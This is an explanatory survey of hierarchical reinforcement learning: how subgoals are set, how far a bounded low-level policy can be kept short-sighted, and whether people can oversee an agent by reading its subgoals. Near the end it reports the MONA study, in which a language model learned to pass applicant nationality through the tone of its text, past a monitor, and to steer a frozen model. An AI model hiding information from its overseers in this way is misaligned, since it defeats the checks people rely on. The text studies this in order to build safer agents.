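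Penalties can also go out of date. If the robot missed cell 9 last week but can reach it today, last week's penalty is wrong but may still be in the replay buffer. Testing therefore brings back some of the non-stationarity that hindsight removed. Gürtler and colleagues acknowledge this but use testing in their own method because they consider it necessary to make the high-level policy respect the low level's limits.

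The grid-world version of HAC doesn't need subgoal testing. It stores a separate value for each subgoal and starts them all very low (−100 or less for the second level if H is 10), so the policy favors subgoals the robot has already reached. This is harder with a neural network because training on one subgoal also changes the values of others.

### What happens without testing

Levy and colleagues compared the standard three-level agent with two variants, one without subgoal testing and one that penalized missed subgoals even when the lower levels were exploring. The standard agent did much better than both.

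Without subgoal testing, the high levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below couldn't reach in H actions. Some levels then had to learn very long sequences of actions, which they hadn't been trained to do. Levy and colleagues found that the critic gave these unrealistic subgoals high values, probably because it had no training examples indicating that the values should be low.

The variant that penalized noisy misses probably failed in the opposite way, by favoring subgoals that were too close. With HAC's exploration settings, a two-action attempt has a 64% chance of containing no completely random action, compared with 11% for a ten-action attempt. One random action doesn't always cause a miss, but the risk grows with distance, so the penalties make nearby subgoals look better than they should. The high-level policy then needs more subgoals to finish the task, and a longer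 sequence takes longer to learn. If this variant penalized every miss and not just those in 30% of attempts, the number of penalties may also have contributed to the failure.

Nearby subgoals are also harder to choose between when the goal is far away. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, He and colleagues, 2026) compares a subgoal k steps toward the goal with one k steps away from it. Their distances to the goal differ by 2k however far away it is, but errors in estimating those distances tend to grow as the goal gets farther away. With k = 10 and independent, normally distributed errors of about 20%, the agent would pick the wrong direction 8% of the time when the goal is 50 steps away and 44% of the time when it is 500 steps away.

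### What keeps the low level's horizon short

The low-level policy had the same reward in the standard agent and in the variant without subgoal testing, but its tasks stayed short only in the standard agent. A reward that depends only on the current subgoal therefore doesn't guarantee a short horizon, because the high-level policy decides how far away that subgoal is.

Because HAC's low-level policy doesn't account for the time limit, a subgoal 200 steps away gives it a 200-step problem to train on. The high-level policy can also set the same subgoal again whenever the attempts run out, which gives the low level time to carry out a long plan. In the extreme case, the high-level policy sets the task's goal as the subgoal. The low-level policy then gets −1 per step until it completes the whole task, so its "narrow" reward is the same as the task reward.

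In Levy and colleagues' experiments, subgoals that the low level could not reach led to poor performance, and the low-level policy did not learn to pursue the whole task skillfully. One reason may be the critic's lower limit, which leaves the policy with little guidance about distant subgoals. A stronger learner might cope better with them. Keeping the low-level policy bounded in HAC therefore depends on a constraint on the high level as well as on the low level's own reward.

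### Giving the high level a stake in success below

Kreidieh and colleagues change the high-level policy's objective by adding a share of the low level's return:

high-level objective = task return + w × low-level return

The low-level policy's reward stays the same. To train the high-level policy, the algorithm feeds its subgoal directly into the low-level networks and calculates how a small change in the subgoal would affect the low level's return. This helps the high-level policy distinguish a bad subgoal from one the robot couldn't carry out.

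In Gather, w was 0.01, so a subgoal that lowers the low-level return by 50 has to add at least 0.5 to the task reward, half the reward for an apple, to be worth choosing. Over ten runs, the method reached an average reward of 4.10, compared with 3.04 for the same hierarchy with w set to 0, and its results varied less between runs. The comparison hierarchy didn't relabel old subgoals, so part of the gain might disappear in a method that does.

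Kreidieh and colleagues also tested a traffic task, in which automated cars on a single-lane highway try to smooth out stop-and-go waves. Their method scored 4,546 and the ordinary hierarchy scored 3,852. In the ant maze, their method made little difference when the ant only had to walk straight ahead, but it learned to reach harder targets several hundred thousand steps sooner than the ordinary hierarchy.

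In Gather, a moderate weight slowed learning at first but led to a better policy. Larger weights slowed learning further or stopped it, without much improvement in the low level's return. This is likely because the easiest subgoal is close to where the ant already stands, so a high-level policy rewarded too heavily for low-level success gains little by moving the ant.

Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, use a measure that gives less credit for easy subgoals:

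R = distance to the subgoal at the end of the period ÷ distance at the start

Lower values are better. A robot that starts 10 units away and ends 3 units away scores 0.3, while one that goes from 5 units to 2 scores 0.4, even though it ends closer. If the robot always stops 1 unit short, a subgoal 2 units away scores 0.5 and one 10 units away scores 0.1. However, a subgoal at the robot's starting position scores a perfect 0 by definition.

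The BrHPO method adds a multiple of R to the high-level policy's training loss, while the high-level critic still learns from the task reward alone. BrHPO also subtracts a multiple of R from the low-level policy's reward at every step. The low-level reward still depends only on the subgoal, but it now partly reflects how the period ends.

Luo and colleagues removed each term in turn on Maze and Push. Removing either one hurt performance, but removing the high-level term hurt it more. This fits the HAC ablation, where changing the high-level policy's subgoals also helped. Too large a weight on the high-level term again reduced exploration. With suitable weights, the success rate on Maze was around 90% for subgoal periods of 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps.

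### Keeping subgoals within k steps

Zhang and colleagues try to limit the high-level policy to subgoals the robot can reach within k steps. They prove that this limit does not reduce the best achievable performance if the environment is deterministic, the low-level policy is perfect, and the robot can get from any state to any other. For example, if the robot has ten steps and the best subgoal is cell 30, choosing cell 10 instead leads to the same ten movements.

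The argument is weaker when the low-level policy is imperfect. In the earlier HIRO example, the robot needed a subgoal of 4.5 to get to about 3.4, and a strict limit could rule out that subgoal. The guarantee is also weaker when transitions between states are random. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 analysis shows that the constraint can then reduce the agent's return, by an amount that depends on those transitions.

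In practice, their method, HRAC, doesn't forbid any subgoal. It adds a penalty to the high-level policy's objective:

penalty = η × max(d/k − 1, 0)

With k = 10 and η = 1, the penalty is 0 for a subgoal 8 steps away, 0.5 for one 15 steps away and 2 for one 30 steps away. Since the penalty is zero everywhere within k steps, it doesn't push subgoals in that range any closer. This may be why larger penalties generally helped HRAC, while too much weight made learning worse in Kreidieh and colleagues' method and in BrHPO.

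HRAC can't calculate the true distance d, so it learns from the robot's past movements. It records which positions the robot has traveled between within k steps and trains a network to distinguish these pairs from others. The movements come from low-level policies at many stages of training, so HRAC counts a subgoal as reachable if some version of the policy has made a similar trip within k steps. This includes fewer subgoals than a perfect policy could reach, but more than the current one can.

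HRAC outperformed HIRO on Gather and on two ant mazes, one of which gave reward only at the target. It did about as well as a version that knew exactly which subgoals were within k steps. It also did better than a version that gave the high-level policy a negative reward for distant subgoals, as HAC does for missed ones. HRAC's penalty indicates which way to move a subgoal to make it acceptable, while a negative reward indicates only that the choice was bad. The negative-reward version used HRAC's distance estimates instead of testing subgoals, so the comparison doesn't show that HRAC is better than subgoal testing.

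CFHRL, an offline method by Ke and colleagues, restricts the choice of target when the agent acts, without a penalty in the objective. It starts with the final goal and checks whether the estimated distance to it is below a threshold. If not, the planner proposes a closer target, and CFHRL repeats the check. With a threshold of 10 steps and a planner that halves the distance each time, a goal 64 steps away is replaced by targets 32, 16 and finally 8 steps away. If the planner reaches its limit on refinements, CFHRL acts on the last target even if it is still too far away.

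The low-level policy learns only from short stretches of recorded movement, so an error by this planner can't lengthen the policy's training tasks. When the policy acts, it might still receive a more distant target than any it trained on.

### Subgoals with unpredictable results

A robot may be able to reach a subgoal without reaching it reliably. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) gives the example of a robot that might squeeze through a narrow doorway but will almost certainly reach a nearby hallway junction. Their method, S3 (stable subgoal selection), adds to HRAC a network that predicts the range of places where the robot could end up after c steps. The high-level policy loses reward if that range is wide.

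S3 measures the width by the total variance of the predicted end states. Suppose the variance rises from 1 for the previous subgoal to 4 for the current one, and the penalty's weight β is 0.1. In the published algorithm, the reward changes by 0.1 × (1 − 4) = −0.3. If the next subgoal again has a variance of 1, the high-level policy gets 0.3 back.

Srivastava and Jerath argue that these changes largely cancel over an episode and so leave the best policy the same. If they are right, S3 places no lasting limit on the high-level policy, which once fully trained would still choose an unpredictable subgoal if it led to more task reward. The cancellation may be imperfect in practice, because the refund depends on the previous subgoal, which isn't part of the state the high-level policy observes.

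A subgoal can have a predictable outcome and still be unreachable. If the robot always gets stuck against the same wall, the result is highly predictable even though the robot never reaches the subgoal behind the wall. S3 relies on HRAC's distance penalty and the task reward to discourage such subgoals.

Srivastava and Jerath trained each method five times for 5 million steps:

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
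|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 37.4% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Push | 18.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Maze | 82.7% | 79.0% | 83.2% |

S3 had a clear advantage only on Fall, where a small error in moving the block can make the task impossible. Distance alone doesn't capture that risk, which may explain why HRAC failed there. HIRO scored far below the 66% originally reported for it on Fall, so S3 outperformed a weak version of HIRO.

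On Push, success rates varied widely between runs. HRAC's standard error was 18.0 percentage points, the same as its average. Five success rates can have a standard error equal to their average only if four of them are zero, so one HRAC run must have succeeded about 90% of the time while the others never did. Results this variable can't show which method is better.

### Changing the low level's objective

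The gap between the subgoals the high level sets and the states the low level can reach is also a reason to change the low-level policy's objective. Wang and colleagues use the high-level critic to score the states the low-level policy is about to enter, which helps the robot avoid local traps. But this makes the low-level policy's objective depend on the whole task, so keeping its subgoals close would no longer be enough to keep the policy bounded.

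HiTS, a method by Gürtler and colleagues, gives each subgoal a deadline and tightens the bound. The low-level policy receives a reward of 1 if it is at the subgoal at the deadline and 0 otherwise. Rewards after the deadline don't count, and the policy observes how much time is left.

An unreachable subgoal in HiTS wastes a period but can't extend the low-level policy's horizon beyond the deadline. HiTS still uses subgoal testing to discourage the high-level policy from setting such subgoals. The high-level policy chooses the length of the period and receives a small penalty for each new subgoal, which encourages longer periods. A designer who wants a short horizon therefore needs to cap the deadline.

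In Platforms, one of Gürtler and colleagues' tasks with moving objects, the agent has to start a platform moving at the right moment so that it can use it later. HiTS succeeded about 86% of the time and HAC about 40%. Some HAC runs learned the task but later stopped solving it as the low-level policy got faster.

Gürtler and colleagues also tried adding an arrival time to HAC's subgoals without changing the rest of the algorithm, but this version did worse than ordinary HAC. If the robot missed the arrival time, it kept pursuing the now unachievable subgoal until it ran out of attempts. In HiTS, the high-level policy sets a new subgoal as soon as the deadline passes.

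## How the high level uses and shapes the low level

The high-level policy can exploit the low-level policy's existing behavior by choosing a subgoal for what the robot will do on the way there, such as moving a block. It also shapes how the low-level policy behaves later, because the subgoals it sets become that policy's training data.

HIRO directly rewards the high level only for using the current low-level policy, so the high level shapes that policy only as a by-product. The high-level critic estimates the task reward that follows a subgoal under the current low-level policy, and its training target includes no reward for improving that policy.

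### A subgoal the ant never reaches

In Push, every block is a cube 8 units wide. The ant starts at (0, 0), the movable block sits at (0, 8) and the target is at (0, 19).

Suppose the ant is at (−5, 8), on the left side of the block, and has to push it to the right. The high-level policy sets the subgoal (10, 0), the largest move it can set along that axis, which would take the ant to (5, 8), just beyond the far side of the block. If the ant can push the block 1 unit in a subgoal period, it ends at (−4, 8), 9 units short. The high-level policy keeps setting the same subgoal, and the ant falls 9 units short each time, but after eight periods the block has moved 8 units and the way to the target is open.

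A subgoal of (1, 0) would accurately describe the ant's movement. But if the low-level policy pushes harder toward distant points, a subgoal 1 unit away might not produce enough force to move the block. The high-level policy would then do better by setting a subgoal the ant can't reach.

HIRO's correction can keep a subgoal that the low-level policy failed to reach. In a simple model, a period lasts two steps, the low-level policy pushes with a force equal to the remaining distance, and the block moves half a unit per step. With a subgoal of 10, the recorded forces are 10 and 9.5. If the subgoal had been the achieved displacement, 1, the policy would have pushed with forces of 1 and 0.5, for a total squared error of 162 relative to the recorded forces. The original subgoal has an error of 0 if the policy hasn't changed, so HIRO keeps it. The high-level critic then learns from the task reward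 and the final state, in which the block is closer to where it needs to be, with no penalty for missing the subgoal.

Most of the gain in task reward comes after the pushing, when the ant walks through the gap. Over the eight periods of pushing, the ant's distance from the target falls only from 12.1 to 11.4 units. Bootstrapping carries the later reward back to the subgoals that moved the block.

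Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), by contrast, would give the high-level policy a penalty of −H for missing the subgoal on the same attempt, wherever the block ended up, if HAC happened to be testing that subgoal. In Levy and colleagues' algorithm, this penalty applies even if the robot reaches the overall goal while missing the subgoal. HAC also records the state the robot reached as if it had been the subgoal. With H = 10, and five more subgoals needed to finish the task, the critic would learn a value of about −5 for "ant at (−4, 8), block 1 unit to the right" and −10 for the point behind the block. The high-level policy would therefore learn to prefer the subgoal that specifies the push.

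HAC discourages the high-level policy from exploiting the low-level policy's behavior, but only when the robot misses the subgoal. If subgoals specify the ant's position but not the block's, the high-level policy can still choose a reachable position so that the ant will move the block on its way there.

HIRO's training allows the situation in the Push example, but there is no direct evidence of how often it occurs. Nachum and colleagues describe trained ants that push the block aside but don't report how often those ants reach their subgoals.

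### Asking for a pose or a higher score

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence because people can look at its agent's subgoals. The agent, Director, learns from camera images. A learned model of the environment compresses what Director has seen into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Every eight steps, the high-level policy chooses a target vector as the subgoal, and the low-level policy gets more reward the more closely the agent's vector matches it. The model can also turn a target vector back into a picture.

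In a humanoid walking task, the high-level policy learned to set a stretched-out pose with open arms as the target. The low-level policy produced energetic forward jumps, which moved the robot along well. The task didn't require open arms, so the pose seems to have been useful for the movement it caused. This is uncertain because the target vectors can also contain velocities, which the pictures don't show. The high-level policy may have been setting a target for forward speed.

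Hafner and colleagues found that in tasks that were easy for the low-level policy, the high-level policy often set an outcome as the goal without specifying the steps toward it. In the video game Pong, the goal was a screen with a higher score, which the low-level policy reached by beating the opponent. In a 3D maze, the goal was the animation that plays whenever the agent collects the reward object.

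Subgoals that include the score get around reward hiding. Director's standard low-level policy receives no task reward, but such a subgoal makes winning points part of its goal-reaching reward. HIRO's ant can't receive one because its subgoals cover only its body's position and posture. To keep the low-level policy bounded, the designer has to keep signs of task success out of both the subgoals and the reward formula.

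### When subgoals are codes

HIRO's high-level policy outputs subgoals as ordinary coordinates, so a person can read the target position directly. Director's high-level policy instead outputs a code with eight slots, each filled with one of eight options, which allows about 16.8 million codes. A decoder network then turns the code into a target vector.

Reading a Director subgoal requires two learned decoders, one from code to vector and one from vector to picture. The picture can omit velocities and include details that don't affect the low-level policy. In a balloon-collecting task, the agent reached the balloons whether or not the wall textures matched those in the goal picture. Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use the pictures to audit failures or to intervene, but they didn't test how well people can predict the agent's behavior from the pictures.

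A code can also discard part of the subgoal. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from fixed datasets, including HIQL, whose subgoal code comes from training the value function. In the paper's example, an agent on a number line can step left or right. If the agent is at 5, the goals 4 and 6 are equally far away and have the same value. A code that keeps only the distance is enough to estimate the value, but it turns both goals into "1", so it doesn't give the low-level policy the direction to step.

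They call a code action-sufficient if it keeps everything about the goal that matters for choosing the next action. In symbols,

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

Here S is the state, G the full goal, Z the code and A the best action. I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much G helps predict A once S and Z are known. The distance code fails this test, but a code that keeps the signed difference between the state and the goal passes it.

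The distance code hides the direction from both the low-level policy and a human reader, so it couldn't serve as a private channel between the two levels. An action-sufficient code could instead hide the destination. For a robot in cell 0 of a corridor, reaching cell 9 or cell 14 requires a step to the right, so the code could merge the two goals without affecting the next action. In a small grid world, Hyeon and colleagues found that a code with only the signs of the displacement supported successful control. A person who could read that code would know which way the robot was about to go but not where it was supposed to stop, whereas coordinates would reveal both.

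There is also some pressure to use codes because they can improve performance. The table shows success rates on two simulated manipulation tasks, averaged over eight runs.

| Form of the subgoal | Two cubes | Three cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Full state, no code | 27% | 23% |
| Code trained to reconstruct the goal | 35% | 24% |
| Code trained to predict value | 26% | 16% |
| Code trained with the low-level policy | 42% | 41% |

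The full state is action-sufficient by definition, but it did much worse than the code trained with the low-level policy. Hyeon and colleagues explain that a full state contains irrelevant detail, which makes the subgoal harder for the high-level policy to predict. The codes that work best here are therefore the ones whose training does the least to preserve information a human reader would want beyond the next action.

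The ant tasks gave the opposite result. When Nachum and colleagues replaced HIRO's coordinates with a learned representation, the agent never succeeded on Maze, Push or Fall, and it averaged 0.03 on Gather. The ant's state vector is short and its coordinates already describe the task well, so a learned representation had little to remove. Coordinates seem practical for a robot with a compact state, while an agent that works from images will probably need a learned representation.

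Training can also make subgoals meaningless. FeUdal Networks, the earlier method with learned goals, has two connected networks that a designer could train as one, letting errors in the low-level policy's actions adjust the goals directly. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, rejected this because the goals would become internal variables with no meaning. They instead trained the high-level policy to predict which directions of change lead to reward, and rewarded the low-level policy for moving in those directions. A goal-reaching reward thus helps oversight as well as learning, because it trains the low-level policy to bring about what the subgoal describes.

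### How subgoals shape the low-level policy

A low-level policy gets better at the subgoals it practices, sometimes at the expense of others. Suppose 95% of the subgoals in the replay buffer lie to the ant's right and 5% to its left. A change of gait would add 0.1 to the reward per step when the ant moves right and subtract 1 when it moves left. The average effect is 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1 = +0.045, so training favors the change. If the subgoals were evenly divided, the average would be −0.45 and training would favor the old gait. A large enough network might learn a separate gait for each direction, but the trade-off appears wherever the two gaits share weights.

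This can create a feedback loop. As the ant gets better at moving right, subgoals on that side earn more task reward, so the high-level policy sets more of them and the ant practices them even more. HIRO adds random noise to its subgoals, which counteracts the loop but may not stop it.

Hafner and colleagues expected that Director might have a similar problem and, without an incentive to reach new states, keep returning to the states its low-level policy had practiced most. They therefore gave the high-level policy a bonus for reaching states that the goal decoder reconstructs badly, which tend to be unfamiliar. Director needed this bonus to learn an ant maze. Adding the bonus to the low-level policy's reward as well made the results worse, because the ant's leg movements became too chaotic.

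Nachum and colleagues used two variants of HIRO to test how much the low-level policy depends on the subgoals it trains on. In one, they trained the low-level policy for 2 million steps on subgoals drawn from a Gaussian distribution, then froze it and trained only the high-level policy. This variant did better than HIRO on Gather but worse on the harder navigation tasks. They argue that the navigation tasks need different low-level behavior at different stages, so it helps if the low-level policy keeps learning as the ant reaches new places. Gather is much the same everywhere, so a general-purpose gait is enough.

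The explanation is reasonable, but freezing the policy changed several things at once. The frozen policy stopped learning after 2 million steps, while HIRO's kept learning throughout the 10-million-step run. The frozen policy also trained on random subgoals rather than useful ones. It probably had little practice in the far parts of the maze or against the correct side of the block, since random subgoals seldom lead there. Any of these differences could account for the losses. The gain on Gather also has more than one possible cause, because freezing the low level removed both its exploration noise and the problem of outdated records.

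In the other variant, the low-level policy kept learning throughout, but the algorithm relabeled its records with randomly sampled subgoals. The agent learned faster at first and then leveled off early. Nachum and colleagues suggest that the low-level policy had to learn to satisfy almost any conceivable goal, not just those the high-level policy set.

This is better evidence of specialization than the frozen policy, because the low level could still learn from every place the ant visited. Another possible explanation is that many of the random subgoals were unreachable, but the 2019 paper by Nachum and colleagues makes this less likely. It tested a version of HIRO with hindsight replay at the low level, which relabels records with states the ant did reach. Plain HIRO was still the best of the hierarchical methods compared.

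The results for both variants measure success at the whole task, so they can't establish how narrow HIRO's low-level policy becomes. A direct test would take the low-level policy from a fully trained agent, give it subgoals that its high-level policy never sets, and compare its accuracy with that of a low-level policy trained on random subgoals. If it did much worse, a new high-level policy couldn't simply reuse the old low-level one.

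Random goals can be good enough when the low-level policy only has to explore. In 2019, Nachum and colleagues trained two policies to control the ant's joints. One learned from the task reward, and the other learned to reach randomly chosen points. The agent switched between them at random, using the goal-reaching policy 20% of the time, and both policies learned from all the experience. This agent matched the hierarchical methods on three of four tasks, but not in a maze where the ant had to push a small block to a target.

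"Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?" concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on the tasks it tested came from better exploration. This doesn't contradict the result with the frozen policy, because a policy used only to explore can miss its goals without harm, while HIRO's low-level policy has to carry out the high-level policy's plan.

### Adding task reward to the low level

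Some designs let the low-level policy learn from the task as well as from its subgoal. In FeUdal Networks, the low-level policy maximizes

task return + α × goal-following return

The constant α sets how much goal-following return counts relative to task return. Suppose that following the current goal earns 1 in goal-following return and nothing from the task, while ignoring it earns 1 from the task. The policy ignores the goal if α is 0.5 and follows it if α is 2. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe this approach as softer than Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding.

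The FeUdal Networks paper reports that its agent dramatically outperformed a non-hierarchical recurrent network on tasks that need memory or long-term credit assignment. But Hafner and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, write that the comparison showed no clear benefit. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixed reward from the rest of the design. The near-zero scores of the HIRO paper's imitation of FeUdal Networks don't isolate it either, because the features that Nachum and colleagues list as copied don't include the low-level policy's share of task reward.

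Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, dropped the goal-reaching reward entirely. Their method, HAAR, starts with six pretrained skills. The high-level policy picks a skill, the low-level policy carries it out for k steps, and each of those steps earns

r_low = [r_high + γV(s′) − V(s)] / k

Here r_high is the task reward collected during the k steps, and V is the high-level policy's estimate of future task reward at the start (s) and end (s′) of those steps. The expression in brackets estimates the high-level advantage, which is how much better those steps went than expected.

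Suppose k is 10, γ is 0.99 and the robot collects no task reward. If it moves from a state worth 4 to one worth 5, the advantage is 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 0.95, which is split across the ten steps, so each step gets a reward of 0.095. If it ends in a state worth 3 instead, each step gets −0.103. All ten steps get the same reward, even if only one of them caused the change in value.

In the sum of these rewards over an episode, the value estimates at the end of one period and the start of the next nearly cancel, which leaves the task return minus a constant. A low-level policy that earns more of its own reward therefore also improves the agent's performance on the task. Li and colleagues prove this for discount factors close to 1, provided only one policy changes at a time and each update improves that policy's own objective. In practice they updated both policies together, which was about twice as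 fast and reached the same final success rate.

HAAR uses Dayan and Hinton's information hiding but not their reward hiding. The low-level policy observes only the robot's joints and the skill it has to perform, not the maze. But its reward depends on V, the total reward the agent expects over the rest of the episode. Lowering the low-level discount factor wouldn't make this policy bounded, because even the reward for a single step reflects the long-term task.

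Li and colleagues compared HAAR with SNN4HRL, which used the same pretrained skills but kept them frozen. HAAR learned faster and reached a higher final score on all three tasks. In a maze for a snake-like swimming robot, it succeeded almost every time after fewer than 200 rounds of training. The ant's skills changed to suit its maze, with one becoming a right turn and another a forward walk. Starting with the trained low-level policy still sped up learning in a mirrored maze and a spiral one.

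These results favor adapting the low-level policy over freezing it, but they don't show that task reward works better than a goal-reaching reward. In the ant maze, HIRO and HAC did no better than a non-hierarchical agent, but Li and colleagues had removed the robot's coordinates from its observations, so neither method could properly measure the distance to a subgoal.

Director provides the cleanest comparison. Hafner and colleagues trained its low-level policy with only the goal-reaching reward, and again with task reward added at half the weight. They used games, simulated robots and 3D mazes, most of which need little long-term planning. With the goal-reaching reward alone, Director learned a wide range of tasks but performed somewhat worse than DreamerV2, a strong agent without a hierarchy. Adding task reward closed the gap, and Director's median score on 55 Atari games then exceeded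 DreamerV2's.

Withholding task reward from the low level reduced performance, though by less than Hafner and colleagues expected. Performance probably dropped because the high-level policy issues a subgoal only every eight steps and can't specify every useful detail of the movement. The comparison covers only these standard benchmarks. On ant mazes and puzzles with very rare rewards, Director succeeded with its low level trained only on the goal-reaching reward, while DreamerV2 learned only the easiest of them.

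### Preparing for the next policy

A low-level policy can also be trained to account for the next subtask but not the whole task. *Developing cooperative policies for multi-stage reinforcement learning tasks* (Erskine and Lehnert, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to cut a cake. A policy trained only to pick up a knife may grasp it by the blade, which makes the next step impossible.

Their method divides a task into a fixed series of subtasks and trains a separate policy and critic for each. When updating a policy, it scores an action with both that policy's own critic and the next one:

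score = η × own critic + (1 − η) × next critic

The method first rescales both critics to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a room has two exits. The nearer one leads to a dead end and scores 1 with the current critic but 0 with the next. The other exit scores 0.8 with the current critic and 1 with the next. The nearer exit has the higher combined score when η = 0.9 (0.9 to 0.82), but the other exit does when η = 0.8 (0.84 to 0.8).

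Erskine and Lehnert tested this in mazes made of such rooms and in a task where a robot arm has to insert a peg into a hole. The table shows the success rate with the best of nine values of η for each task.

| Task | Cooperative policies | Separate policies that ignore each other | One policy for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| Three rooms | 62% | 20% | 0% |
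| Four rooms | 79% | 14% | 0% |
| Peg in hole | 40% | 13% | 11% |

In the two-room maze, the separate policies did well at first and then got worse. As the policy for the first room got better at its own subtask, it took the shorter path to the dead end more often. A bounded policy can thus lower performance on the whole task by getting better at its subtask, if that subtask leaves out something that matters later.

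Choosing the best η for each task after seeing the results makes the cooperative policies look better than they would in ordinary use. With η = 0.5, they succeeded only 5%, 6% and 0% of the time in the three mazes, worse than policies that ignored each other. Erskine and Lehnert think that a policy with equal weights can't settle on either objective. In the three-room maze, the success rate rose to 78% when each policy had its own weight. The best setting for the second policy was η = 1, which gives the third room no weight, so only the first policy benefited from looking ahead.

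This method deliberately gives the low-level policy an incentive to reach states from which the next subtask will go well. A similar incentive arises in HIRO, though not by design, when the low-level training target includes the value of the next subgoal. This method's incentive extends one subtask ahead, whereas HAAR's extends to the end of the episode.

A high-level policy might achieve much the same result as the cooperative method without changing the low level's objective. In these experiments, the designers fixed the subtasks, and the reward for the first room didn't depend on which exit the robot used. In HIRO or HAC, the high-level policy could learn to set a subgoal at the correct exit. The cooperative method is more useful when a subgoal can't easily capture what the next policy needs, such as a firm grip on the right part of a peg.

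### One network or two

The two levels can also affect each other through shared weights, even if each keeps its own reward. In their 2019 paper, Nachum and colleagues combined HIRO's separate networks for the two levels into a single network with a different output for each, and performance dropped. The same change also hurt their non-hierarchical agents that used several policies. The drop was especially large for HIRO and for the agent that alternated between pursuing the task and pursuing random goals. In both, one policy learns to reach goals while the other learns to solve the task.

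One plausible reason is interference, since a change to the shared weights that helps one policy can make the other worse. The combined network may also have had less capacity than two separate ones, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a designer can keep task information out of the low-level policy's weights without giving up performance on these tasks.

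## Whether bounded parts make a bounded system

In both HIRO and HAC, only the low-level policy moves the robot, and it earns reward only for reaching subgoals. This suggests a hopeful argument about the whole agent:

1. Training rewards the low-level policy only for reaching its current subgoal.
2. The low-level policy therefore gains nothing from plans that extend past that subgoal.
3. Every effect the agent has on the world comes from the low-level policy's torques.
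4. The agent as a whole therefore doesn't pursue long-range plans.

### Where the argument breaks

The low-level policy does gain from longer plans if its training target includes the value of the next subgoal, or if the high-level policy sets subgoals too far away to reach in one period. A designer can address both problems, so suppose that the low-level policy is indifferent to everything after its current subgoal.

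It still doesn't follow that a system made of bounded parts is bounded. A taxi driver who is paid by the trip and knows only the next address can drive one leg of a journey that someone else spent months planning. In HIRO and HAC, the high-level policy sets the low-level policy's goals and learns from the whole task.

HIRO's high-level policy discounts distant rewards less than an ordinary agent with the same discount factor, because it applies the factor of 0.99 once per subgoal instead of once per step. In a 500-step episode with 50 subgoals, a reward in the last subgoal period counts 61% as much as one in the first. If a single policy applied the factor at every step, a reward on the last step would count 0.7% as much as one on the first.

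*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a graphical test in which an agent can have an incentive to control part of its environment if a causal chain runs from its action, through that part, to its reward. In Push, such a chain runs from the high-level policy's subgoal through the low-level policy to the ant's movements, then to the block and finally to the task reward, even though the low-level policy is bounded.

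The argument does support the weaker conclusion that if the low-level policy has no long-range plans of its own, any such plan must be in the high-level policy and can affect the joints only through subgoals. Someone looking for a long-range plan in a HIRO episode could therefore examine 50 subgoals of about fifteen numbers each instead of 4,000 separate torques.

### Reading and restricting subgoals

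The best defense of the hopeful argument is that people can control the agent through its subgoals. A person or a program could read each subgoal and block the dangerous ones, or require approval before the robot acts. The low-level policy's narrow reward gives it no incentive to help the high level get around the check.

However, a rule about target points doesn't restrict the route between them. If a designer forbids targets inside a strip 4 units wide, HIRO's high-level policy can still set a target on the far side, and the ant may walk straight through the strip.

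The effect of a subgoal also changes as the low-level policy learns. In the earlier example of a robot on a line, a subgoal of 8 took the robot to 3.5 under the old low-level policy and to 6 under the new one. Suppose a fragile object stands at 5. A person who had watched the robot under the old policy could reasonably approve a subgoal of 8, but under the new policy the robot would hit the object. HIRO's relabeling adjusts the high-level critic's training data to reflect what each subgoal now does, but it doesn't update the person's list of safe subgoals.

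Drift is less of a problem in HAC because each subgoal is meant to describe where the robot will end up, and that description should become more accurate as the low-level policy improves. In either method, a designer could also freeze the low-level policy before approving any subgoals, but the robot would then stop adapting to new places. If the subgoals are learned codes, a person also has to trust the decoder.

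### A monitored channel that carried hidden information

Checking subgoals is harder if the high-level policy can learn to get past the check. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a comparable arrangement in *MONA* with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then judge the application from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

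The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's budget more doubtfully than that of a Welsh applicant with identical finances. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels and changed nothing else, the model's performance dropped sharply.

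In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone. They think this is because the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. Hidden messages can therefore appear even without a penalty that encourages them.

In this experiment, unlike in HIRO, the same model carried out both steps and learned from the final result in both. HIRO's low-level policy isn't trained on the task, so it has no incentive to develop a private code with the high level. Another version of the experiment is closer to HIRO. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the rewriting model was rewarded according to how that decision turned out. The rewriting model learned to steer the frozen one through tone, even though the frozen model wasn't rewarded for responding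 to it. A high-level policy might likewise find harmless-looking subgoals that exploit the tendencies of a bounded low-level policy.

### Approving subgoals in advance

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The method trains a policy only on the reward for its present step, and an overseer supplies the foresight:

training reward = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. In the loan task, a model trained this way scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality label didn't affect its decisions.

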